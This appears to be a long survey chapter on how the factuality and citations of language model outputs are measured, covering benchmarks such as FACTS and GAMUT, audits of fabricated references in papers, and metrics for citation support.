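The verdict "not enough information" matters because a knowledge base can lack evidence for true claims. FActScore lacks this verdict and counts every unsupported claim against the response, and Wang and colleagues' main results also merge refuted sentences with those that lack evidence. Suppose 90 of a response's 100 claims are true, and the base contains no errors but covers only 70 percent of the true claims. Even a perfect verifier will find support for only 63 claims. For an equally accurate response on a subject where the base covers 40 percent of the true claims, it will find support for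 only 36. This gap comes entirely from the base's coverage but looks like a difference in accuracy.

Cheng and colleagues had three annotators rate each proposed answer to the FACTS questions that models must answer from memory. Annotators had to call an answer inaccurate if reliable sites contradicted it, if sources disagreed, or if they found no support online. This strict rule is sensible for an answer key, because discarding a good question does little harm. It would be unfair for grading a model's responses, since it would count true but poorly documented claims as errors.

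### When the knowledge base is outdated, wrong or inconsistent

If the knowledge base contains an old copy of a policy, the verifier accepts responses that repeat the old rule and flags those that give the new one. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored their responses to 22 of the questions against its own benchmark answers. The chatbots sometimes presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. To catch such errors, a verifier needs to know the time and place a claim refers to and have an up-to-date knowledge base that covers both.

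Test designers often avoid outdated answers by choosing facts that don't change. For the FACTS test of web search, three people checked that each answer was correct, the only possible answer, and unlikely to change within five years. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests therefore leave out fast-changing information, which is a main reason people search the web.

A wrong entry in the knowledge base has the same effect as an outdated one. In one FACTS example, the user asked what a pictured locomotive was and when it was introduced. The reference answer gave 1949. The model replied that the type was introduced in 1939 and that this particular locomotive was built in 1945, so the judge recorded a contradiction. The judge compared the dates with the reference and could not check whether 1949 was right, or whether the user meant the type or the individual locomotive.

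If sources disagree, the designer of the check has to decide how to handle the conflict. Cheng and colleagues accept a range of 203 to 206 °C for the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene. ElementCheck returns "not enough information" when it cannot resolve a conflict. Without such a rule, results can be arbitrary. For example, if a knowledge graph contains both 1931 and 1937 as the bridge's opening year, a program that looks for any matching entry will accept either.

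### What a response leaves out

A response about a medicine could contain only supported claims and still omit a dangerous interaction with another drug. FActScore cannot detect the omission, and neither can F1 at K, which only counts claims. To find omissions, a verifier needs a list of what a complete answer should contain.

FACTS includes a simple version of this check. For answers based on a supplied document, judges first check whether the document supports the answer and then whether the answer addresses the request. A vague answer counts as inaccurate even if the document supports every word, such as saying a company "faced challenges" when the user asked why its revenue fell.

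*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) presents GAMUT, a set of 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. A typical question asks what a dish is, what goes into it and how to prepare it. For each question, a language model researched the subject on the web and drafted a list of what a good answer contains, and people then revised the list.

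The lists distinguish facts that every answer needs from open-ended sets where any reasonable selection will do. They can also require steps to be in a certain order. Fixed rules turn each list into simple checks, 15 per question on average, and sort them into three levels of importance. For example, if a question asks for dishes that use a certain ingredient and the list has seven, one check at the highest level is whether the answer names at least two of them. Seven more checks, one for each dish, are at the next level down. Only 2 percent of the questions could use a plain list of separate facts instead.

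A language model marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. The score for one level of importance is:

(met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) ÷ (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

For example, an answer that meets four of six checks, partly meets one and misses one scores 4.5/6, or 0.75. If it had given a wrong fact instead of leaving the last one out, it would score (4.5 − 2)/7, or 0.36. The final score weights the three levels at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so an answer that covers all the essential content and nothing else gets 0.6.

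Chen and colleagues tested 14 models, four of which appear here:

| Model | GAMUT score | Met | Partly met | Missing | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 55.2% | 11.5% | 29.2% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 45.3% | 13.5% | 38.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 39.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1% | 14.2% | 9.2% | 68.3% | 8.3% |

All of these models left out far more than they got wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the list least often but omitted more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a measure that counted only errors would have ranked Claude higher. Some omissions happened because models failed to recognise what was in the picture. When the question named the subject, Gemini's score rose to 73.7 percent and GPT-5.4's to 58.5 percent.

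GAMUT has the opposite limitation to FActScore. Naming a dish outside the seven doesn't change an answer's score, whether the dish is real or invented. A full assessment therefore also requires checking the individual claims.

The results may also be biased towards Gemini 3.1 Pro, which drafted the lists, graded the answers and came first. Chen and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude Opus 4.8 and got the same ranking, and no score changed by more than 1.8 points. This largely rules out bias in the grading, but the lists may still favour the kind of content Gemini tends to include, despite two rounds of human revision.

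### Scores of current models

The four FACTS tests use different standards, so their average mixes several kinds of factuality. These are the December 2025 scores of the leading model from each of three companies:

| Test | Standard | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | A document supplied with the question | 69.0% | 69.6% | 62.1% |
| Multimodal | A list of facts written by people, plus the image and common knowledge | 46.1% | 44.1% | 39.2% |
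| Parametric | A recorded answer confirmed in Wikipedia, with no search allowed | 76.4% | 55.8% | 30.6% |
| Search | A recorded answer, with web search allowed | 83.8% | 77.7% | 73.2% |
| Average | | 68.8% | 61.8% | 51.3% |

Claude 4.5 Opus answered less than a third of the Parametric questions correctly but nearly three quarters of the Search questions, which shows that one factuality score is a poor guide to another. The gap does not measure the benefit of searching, because the two sets of questions differ. Only Grounding tests whether a given text supports the answer, and it does not test whether that text is true.

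In the Multimodal test, an accurate answer must cover the essential facts and contradict nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts in 67.7 percent of its answers and avoided contradictions in 58.8 percent, but did both in only 46.9 percent. GPT-5 covered the essential facts less often but also had fewer answers with contradictions, and its score was similar.

Cheng and colleagues selected hard questions, so the scores are not error rates for everyday use. They kept a Parametric question only if five open-weight models had all failed to answer it, and they dropped Search questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Gemini models also helped produce the answer keys and graded many of the responses. Human annotators checked the keys, and a mixed panel of judges produced the same ranking on the Parametric test, which makes a large bias towards Gemini less likely on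 that test.

In March 2026 The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that follows AI benchmarks, reported that a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had taken the lead on the leaderboard with an average of 67.7 percent, including 85.6 percent on Search and 78.9 percent on Parametric. That average is lower than the 68.8 percent Cheng and colleagues reported for Gemini 3 Pro, so the two sets of figures may not be directly comparable. The newsletter still listed Gemini 2.5 Pro first among 21 models on the Multimodal test, at 46.9 percent.

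Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests the most recent models on factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, answering 79 percent of questions correctly at its highest setting. Its net score, which adds points for correct answers and subtracts them for wrong ones, is 67 out of 100. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable 5.2 answered about 12 percent of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21 percent it did not get right.

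Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4 percent, because it declined to answer or gave a partial answer to nearly all of those questions. The small model LFM3-1.7B comes third, at 8 percent. A model can achieve a low rate by declining whenever it is unsure, so the rate has to be read together with accuracy.

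## Checking whether a cited work exists

When an answer cites a source, a verifier first has to check whether the source exists. Even published references can fail this check. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain because its references could not be verified. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that the commentary's authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed IDs, the catalogue numbers of biomedical papers, into formatted references. The commentary listed more than ten references, most of which do not appear in any public database.

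Lawyers, consultants and governments have also had problems with AI hallucinations. A New York lawyer faced sanctions in 2023 for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, as Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) note in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full*, reports hallucinations in a KPMG report on AI, and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, describes five cases involving governments. Fabricated references can also misuse real people's names. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how a journal editor wrote to the scholar Sarah Richardson about a hallucinated citation involving her work.

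### From a reference list to a verdict

Most checking programs follow roughly the same steps:

1. Extract the reference list from the paper.
2. Parse each reference into title, authors, year, venue and any identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code registered for a publication).
3. Look up the identifier and compare the title registered under it with the cited title.
4. If that doesn't settle the matter, search several catalogues by title, such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.
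5. Score how closely the best record matches, and classify the reference as found, uncertain or absent.

The match has to be approximate because real references contain typos and abbreviations. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, count the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other:

similarity = 1 − changes ÷ length of the longer title

Some programs flag a reference if no record's title has a similarity of at least 0.9 to the cited title. But "Steelwork of the Marrowby Bridge" and "Stonework of the Marrowby Bridge" differ in only three of 32 characters, so their similarity is 0.91 and the program would accept one title as a match for the other. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) therefore also requires each important word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record.

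Other programs combine several fields. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, rate the agreement of each field from 0 to 1 and compute:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

A score of at least 0.85 means "existing", a score from 0.60 up to 0.85 means "unresolved", and anything lower means "fabricated". If a reference has the title, year and venue of a real paper but invented authors, it scores 0.80 and counts as unresolved. If one of four invented names happens to match an author of the paper, the score rises to 0.85 and the reference counts as existing.

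Unresolved references, the middle category, can be either fabricated or real. When Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 35 of them by hand, they judged 16 to be fabricated and 4 to be real, and could not decide on the other 15.

### Why a failed match is not proof of fabrication

A program can fail to find a real work at any of these steps. It may misread the reference, or the work may be a thesis, a blog post or a workshop paper that the catalogues don't cover. Authors also rename papers after others have cited them.

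Sometimes the catalogue is wrong. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined 828 references from computing education papers in which the references' listed authors seemed not to match the catalogue. In 229 cases, the printed paper was correct and the catalogue's copy of the reference was faulty. One record had "Ches nevar" instead of "Chesñevar".

The lookup can also fail. The first check in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical questions, overstated fabrication more than tenfold. The program sent too many requests, so catalogues temporarily refused some, and it recorded those refusals as missing works. After a corrected check, only about 35 of 4,863 identifiers (0.7 percent) turned out to be fabricated. İlter's program avoids this mistake by keeping "not found" separate from "not checked".

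*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested AI agents on legal citations. Most agents found over 80 percent of the non-existent cases, but none could reliably detect wrong page numbers. The correct page numbers are often available only in the paid databases Westlaw and LexisNexis.

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checking tools on 104 references from three documents. They had verified 71 references by hand and found problems in the other 33, ranging from wrong DOIs to works they couldn't trace.

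| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

Only about half of the best tool's flags were correct, even though nearly a third of the references had problems. Fabrications are much rarer in ordinary papers. If 4 in 1,000 references were fabricated and Hallucinator performed as it did here, it would raise more than 100 false alarms for each fabrication it caught. Three documents are too few to give reliable error rates, but someone has to check the flags by hand.

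### Estimating a total without judging single references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the number of fabricated references without determining which ones were fabricated. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. Their first search matched 95.1 percent. A language model then removed entries that were not academic references and repaired badly parsed titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54 percent, or about 1.7 million references. A final Google Scholar search resolved some of these.

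Many of the remaining references are real works that the program failed to match. The unmatched share was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022, before language models came into wide use, so Zhao and colleagues treat that level as the normal error rate and count only the excess.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1.0 percent of references were unmatched before language models, and that 1.4 percent of 100,000 references are unmatched in a later month. Ordinary errors would account for 1,000 of the 1,400 unmatched references, leaving an estimated 400 fabrications. The method doesn't identify which 400 are fabricated. An unmatched reference picked at random has a 29 percent chance of being fabricated, so anyone who accused the author who cited it of fabrication would probably be wrong.

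| Archive | Main subjects | References checked | Estimated fabricated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

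The first three archives hold preprints, which are papers that authors post without waiting for peer review. PubMed Central holds journal articles. Zhao and colleagues checked a 10 percent sample of those articles and seem to have scaled the monthly number up to the whole archive.

The widely quoted total of 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 is partly a projection. The data end in August, and Zhao and colleagues assumed that the trend continued to December.

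Several findings suggest that language models caused much of the increase. Papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more unmatched references, and so did the arXiv subfields where such writing was more common (a correlation of 0.44). But the total also depends on the assumption that ordinary matching errors stayed at their earlier level. If authors began to cite more works that the catalogues don't cover, some of the excess references are to real works.

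Other features of the method bias the estimate downward. The method checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. The Google Scholar step also accepts a title that several papers cite, so a fabricated reference can pass once enough authors have copied it. Zhao and colleagues consider their total a lower bound, though it could also be too high.

Badalova and Mayr compare this audit with one in *The Lancet*, which found far fewer fabricated references in biomedicine. It counted 4,046 in papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, about half of what Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central in a single month. The *Lancet* audit checked only references with a DOI or PubMed ID, and counted one as fabricated only if the identifier pointed to a different work and the auditors could not find the title anywhere. It therefore missed fabricated references without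 an identifier, which probably explains part of the gap, but nobody has shown that this explains all of it. Both audits found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* data, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in early 2026.

Most affected papers contain only a few suspicious references. On arXiv, the share of papers with a small proportion of unmatched references (up to 10 percent) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points.

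Existing quality controls remove few fabricated references. Moderators at arXiv screen submissions but do not systematically check reference lists. The manuscripts they rejected had a much higher rate of fabricated references, 2.2 percent by August 2025, but an estimated 78.8 percent of all non-existent references got through. Zhao and colleagues also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, which still contained 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references. This figure may be somewhat too high, because some unmatched references are real and editors have no reason to remove those.

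### A re-audit that withdrew its own figure

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any work. İlter withdrew the figure in November because the program used to check the citations had created most of the apparent fabrications.

When the program extracted references from PDF files, it often lost the space between a DOI and the text after it. It then looked up the DOI with "URLhttps" and more attached to the end, got no result, and recorded the identifier as hallucinated. It also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. None of the 939 citations it had called phantoms was a fabricated reference. The new audit automatically confirmed that 652 were real works. Another 208 matched nothing in the papers' reference lists and were probably fragments of tables and captions.

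For the new audit, İlter read the references from the papers' LaTeX source files. Of the 9,012 references that could be checked, 13 (0.14 percent) were fabricated.

This problem affects the audit by Zhao and colleagues less, because parsing errors that occur at a steady rate are part of the baseline and cancel out, and because about 61 percent of the arXiv papers came with LaTeX files. İlter's rate of 0.14 percent is lower than the 0.39 percent Zhao and colleagues found for arXiv, but 11 of the 13 fabrications İlter found were in two papers. With so much clustering, another sample of 50 papers could easily give a rate several times higher or close to zero, so the two results do not clearly conflict.

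Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One cites the real paper Self-Refine with its correct arXiv number, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. A program that only checks whether the arXiv number is valid would accept it.

Automatic checks missed most of these references. The first pass produced 49 candidates, but only 5 of the 13 fabrications were among them. The other 8 fabrications looked enough like real works to count as partial matches. An automatic comparison of author names flagged only 2 of the 9 chimeric references, and İlter found the rest by reading the entries with help from Claude. No second person checked these judgments.

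### Counts confirmed by hand

Sakai and colleagues searched for non-existent references in 17,842 papers from the language technology conferences ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in 2024 and 2025. Their program flagged 2,950 papers, and they checked each by hand until they found a non-existent reference or cleared the paper. They found at least one non-existent reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. More than half of the 295 were at EMNLP 2025, and these made up 3.7 percent of that conference's papers.

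Nine in ten flagged papers had no confirmed fabrication, but papers with more flagged references were more likely to have one. Of the papers with one flagged reference, 5 percent had a confirmed fabrication, compared with 77 percent of those with four or more.

The true number probably exceeds 295, because the program mainly checked references that mentioned arXiv or the conferences' own publisher, and the researchers gave authors the benefit of the doubt. Sakai and colleagues also warn that a non-existent reference does not prove that the citing author used AI, since authors may copy faulty entries from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

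Denny and colleagues narrowed 113,588 references in computing education papers to 464 candidates and confirmed 30 fabrications in 14 papers. Thirteen seemed to be entirely invented. The other 17 gave a real title with false details, including some or all of the authors. One attributed a paper on AI code generation to three prominent researchers in the field who did not write it. At the largest conference in the study, the number of confirmed fabrications rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

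Conferences have begun to enforce checks on references. ACL rejected over 100 papers it had already accepted for 2026, after experts confirmed that references flagged by a program did not exist. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, also rejects papers with hallucinated references. GPTZero, which sells detection software, says that its program will check every reference submitted to EMNLP 2026 and that senior committee members will verify the flags.

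These counts stop in early 2026 at the latest, so we can't tell from them whether the problem is still growing. In late November, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past".

### References that models write from memory

Published papers show only the fabrications that authors failed to remove. To see how often models fabricate references, Zhao, Tang and Qian asked four models without search tools to write short academic texts with references. The models were an unspecified version of Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o, LLaMA 3.1-8B and Qwen 2.5-14B, all since replaced by newer ones. They produced 17,443 references on 144 topics under five sets of instructions.

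| Model | Confirmed to exist, plain request | Survey-style request | Recent works only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 47.5% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 20.3% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 6.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% |

The program confirmed no more than 47.5 percent of any model's references under any instructions. When the request limited the publication years, the models almost always gave years in the right range, but the program could confirm far fewer of the works. These are minimum rates, because some of the unresolved references are real. Adjusting for the hand check raises the highest rate to about 52 percent.

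In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it, again without search. The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3 percent of their responses. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of all 26 models, 10.2 percent, but declined to answer about half the time. When it answered, 21.3 percent of its references were fabricated.

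The task may have been unusually hard. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was a fabricated one from a published paper, so a suitable real work may not always exist.

Models that named a real paper often got its authors wrong. Across all 26 models, the journal was correct in 97 percent of verifiable references, but the author list was correct in only 52 percent. When the list was wrong, the first author was usually right and the others were invented. GPT-5.5 gave a verifiable reference in 75.8 percent of its responses but got every detail right in only 48.1 percent.

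### References from models that can search

Search helps, but a model can find the right paper and still write a faulty reference. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), models with search, including GPT-5, filled in 83.6 percent of the reference fields correctly, but fewer than half of the references were correct in every field. The models often found the paper but then filled in its details from memory instead of copying them. Accuracy was 92.7 percent for popular papers and 65.0 percent for papers published after the models' training data ended. A program could avoid many of these errors by copying the catalogue record into the reference list.

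Many search systems cite web addresses instead of formal references. Rao and colleagues tested whether each address worked. If it didn't, they checked whether the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had ever saved a copy. They classified broken addresses with a saved copy as dead links and those without one as hallucinated. This method can label a real page's address as hallucinated, because the archive doesn't save every page.

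By this measure, each of the ten systems hallucinated between 3.0 and 13.3 percent of its addresses. Google's research agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, while OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5 percent. About two thirds of the OpenAI agent's broken addresses had once worked, which suggests that it had found them through a real search.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool for checking web addresses and let them correct their answers. The share of addresses confirmed as broken fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify 10 to 20 percent of the addresses, often because a site blocked automated visits, but most of those the researchers sampled worked in a real browser. The much smaller GPT-5-nano used the tool but kept proposing addresses that had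 already been flagged.

More recent agents still differ in how often the works they cite exist. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) reports that research agents either missed references or hallucinated them when asked to find the studies behind a 2006 review of heart-muscle measurements. In *OpenBioRQ*, 99.8 percent of the identifiers from DeepSeek-V4 existed, compared with 84.7 percent from GLM-5.1, which supplied some clinical trial numbers from memory. Across all the agents in that test, about one in six of the real citations did not support the claim they were cited for.

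## Checking whether a cited source supports the claim

A cited source can exist but not support the sentence that cites it. To check for support, a verifier has to decide which claims each citation covers, get the text of the source, and compare the claims with the text. Studies differ in how they do each step, so they can report very different rates of support for similar answers.

### Pairing citations with claims

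Suppose an answer has three sentences: work on the Marrowby Bridge began in 1929, engineers sank the piers from barges, and the bridge opened in 1931. The only citation comes at the end, so it could cover all three sentences or just the last.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that finds the citations in a report by parsing its formatting, then splits the text into sentences. It pairs each citation with the sentence before it and any uncited sentences before that in the same passage, so a single citation after three sentences applies to all three. Models often do use one citation for several related sentences, but this rule also checks the source against sentences that the model may have written from memory. A program that pairs the citation only with the last sentence would count the first two as uncited, even if they came from the same source.

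The width of the window searched for a citation can greatly affect the share of claims counted as cited. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests how well models back up medical claims with quotations, measured this share with windows of different widths. For GPT-4.1-mini, it rose from 47.7 percent with the narrowest window to 86.3 percent with the widest. For Claude Opus 5, it rose only from 97.9 to 98.3 percent, because that model puts a citation close to nearly every claim.

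A verifier can also have a language model read the text and decide which citations belong to which sentence, as Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) do in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* This works better on untidy writing, but it adds another judgment that can be wrong.

### Citation recall and precision

In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that automates the measures human annotators applied in the 2023 audit of search engines. A system receives a question and a set of 100-word passages, and writes an answer with up to three citations per sentence. An entailment model then decides whether given passages, joined together, entail a given sentence.

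A sentence has a citation recall of 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages together entail it. Otherwise its recall is 0.

Citation precision applies to each citation separately. A citation is irrelevant if both of these hold:

- its passage alone does not entail the sentence;
- the sentence's other citations still entail it when the program leaves this one out.

A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Otherwise its precision is 0. The program averages recall over sentences and precision over citations.

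Take the sentence "The Marrowby Bridge opened in 1931 and cost £90,000", with three citations:

| Cited source | What it gives | Entails the sentence alone? | Do the other two entail it? | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County report | Year and cost | Yes | No | 1 |
| Newspaper | Year only | No | Yes | 0 |
| Ferry timetable | Neither | No | Yes | 0 |

Recall is 1, because the three sources together entail the sentence, and average precision is 1/3. The newspaper gets the same score as the timetable even though it supports half of the sentence. The human raters who checked ALCE gave credit for partial support, so they would have put precision at 2/3. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which may be one reason the program's judgments matched the raters' less closely on precision (a kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than on recall (0.70).

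The newspaper's score also depends on what else the sentence cites. If the answer cites only the newspaper and a council budget that gives the cost, neither source is enough alone, so neither can be left out and both get a precision of 1. If the answer adds a second newspaper that gives the same year, the program can drop either newspaper without losing support. Both newspapers then score 0, although the sentence needs one of them.

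ALCE also measures fluency and correctness, because a system can get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top passage and citing it. Selecting answers by their citation score can also inflate it. When Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each factual question and kept the one with the highest citation recall, the automatic score rose by 8.6 points but the human raters' score rose by only 4.6.

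Results also depend on whether a study counts sentences or whole responses. If each sentence in a ten-sentence response has a 90 percent chance of being supported, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are supported is about 35 percent. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Wu and others found in 2025 that 50 to 90 percent of responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support.

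### Partial and joint support

*CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence stating that a network hub repeats everything it receives, whereas a switch can direct traffic. The cited passage supports only the claim about the hub, and nothing else the system retrieved supports the claim about the switch. A reader who trusts the citation will believe both claims, but removing the citation would leave the claim about the hub without a source.

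ALCE gives this sentence a recall of 0, the same as if the passage had been about cooking. A verifier can instead split the sentence into two claims, or add a verdict of "partly supported". The second option leaves open how to count the partial cases, and there may be many of them. *OpenBioRQ* sorted the real citations from three biomedical agents into three groups:

| Agent | Citations | Supported | Partly supported | Not supported |
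|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |

DeepSeek-V4's success rate is 87 percent if partial support counts and 41 percent if it doesn't. A language model judged the support after reading only the title and abstract of each cited paper, so some claims it rated as partly supported may be fully supported in the body of the paper.

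Some sentences need several sources at once, like the one that takes the year from a newspaper and the cost from a budget. ALCE joins the passages before testing them. Onweller and colleagues test each source separately, so the newspaper and the budget would probably both fail, even though together they support the whole sentence. But if the newspaper and the budget describe different bridges, the joined text may seem to support a sentence that is true of neither.

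### Changed details and misplaced citations

A small change in wording can leave a claim unsupported by its source. If the county report states that the bridge opened to pedestrians in 1931, it does not support the claim that cars crossed it that year. If the report gives £90,000 as an estimate, it does not support a sentence that presents the figure as certain. Such changes are easy to miss because the sentence and the source share nearly all their words. An extract can also omit a qualification that came just before it in the document. In two research systems that Hirsch and colleagues tested, 3.8 and 6.4 percent of extracts had lost context they needed.

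A cited page may also be out of date, even if it was correct when it was written. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on 225 facts that had changed since the models' training. In August 2026, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It said he was and cited an old article on PayPal's own site, but Enrique Lores had taken over in March. A verifier that checks the sentence against the article but ignores the article's date could pass the citation.

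More often, the cited page contradicted the outdated answer. When the researchers asked open questions and requested a source, this happened with 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to up-to-date answers. Many of the models had answered from the short extracts in the search results. Across all types of question, cited pages contradicted 6.4 percent of answers when the model had opened no page, compared with 2.3 percent when it cited a page it had opened. The least accurate model, Qwen3-8B, also opened pages least often, so skipping the page may not explain the whole difference.

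A true claim can also cite a source that doesn't support it. In one of ALCE's tests, ChatGPT answered without passages, and a program then cited the best-matching passage for each sentence. On "why" and "how" questions, these answers contained more of the expected facts than answers written from passages (18.6 percent compared with 12.0), but their citation recall was 15.5 percent, compared with 51.1. Gao and colleagues found that the model often wrote correct sentences that didn't resemble any of the retrieved passages.

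### Looking beyond the cited passage

Xu and colleagues argue that testing whether the cited passage entails the sentence is too narrow. Systems usually retrieve much more than they cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited 13.3 percent of its search results in the real conversations analysed. An entailment test covers only the cited passages, so citing a film script that explains inertia earns full marks even if the system also retrieved a physics textbook. Citing a source that supports only part of the sentence earns no credit, even if nothing better was available. The test also penalises uncited sentences that need no citation, such as one that restates the question or adds up figures from earlier in the answer.

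For CiteEval, annotators saw the question, up to ten retrieved passages and the whole answer. They worked through each sentence in three steps:

1. They decided whether the sentence came from the passages, the user's question, earlier sentences in the answer or the model's own knowledge.
2. If it came from the passages, they listed edits that would improve its citations, such as deleting a misleading one or adding missing evidence.
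3. They rated the original citations from 1 to 5 in light of those edits.

In the automatic version, GPT-4o follows the same steps. One way of computing the rating gives each type of edit its own penalty, which Xu and colleagues estimated from the human ratings. Missing citations lowered a rating more than unnecessary ones did.

The automatic ratings correlated at 0.73 with the human ratings of single sentences, compared with 0.41 for ALCE's recall. Much of this gap may come from the judge, because ALCE used an older and smaller entailment model. A recall measure that also used GPT-4o reached 0.61. The human raters also followed CiteEval's guidelines, which favours a measure built on those guidelines.

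CiteEval does not rate sentences that come from the model's own knowledge, and its guidelines put unsupported facts in that group. An invented sentence is therefore left out of the score instead of lowering it. CiteEval helps developers check whether their system chose the best citations, but users of commercial systems usually can't apply it because they see only the sources that the system cites.

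### Working links to pages that lack the claim

Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers tested reports that 14 models wrote after searching the web. A program fetched every cited page and scored each citation on whether the link works, whether the page is about the same topic as the sentence citing it, and whether the page supports the facts in that sentence. A language model scored the last two, and the researchers calibrated its judgments on support by reviewing 50 to 100 of them by hand.

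| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent of pages were relevant, but only 39 to 77 percent supported the facts. A reader who clicks on a citation will usually find a relevant page and may assume that it supports the claim. The three open-weight models produced a report with citations for only 17 to 40 percent of the questions.

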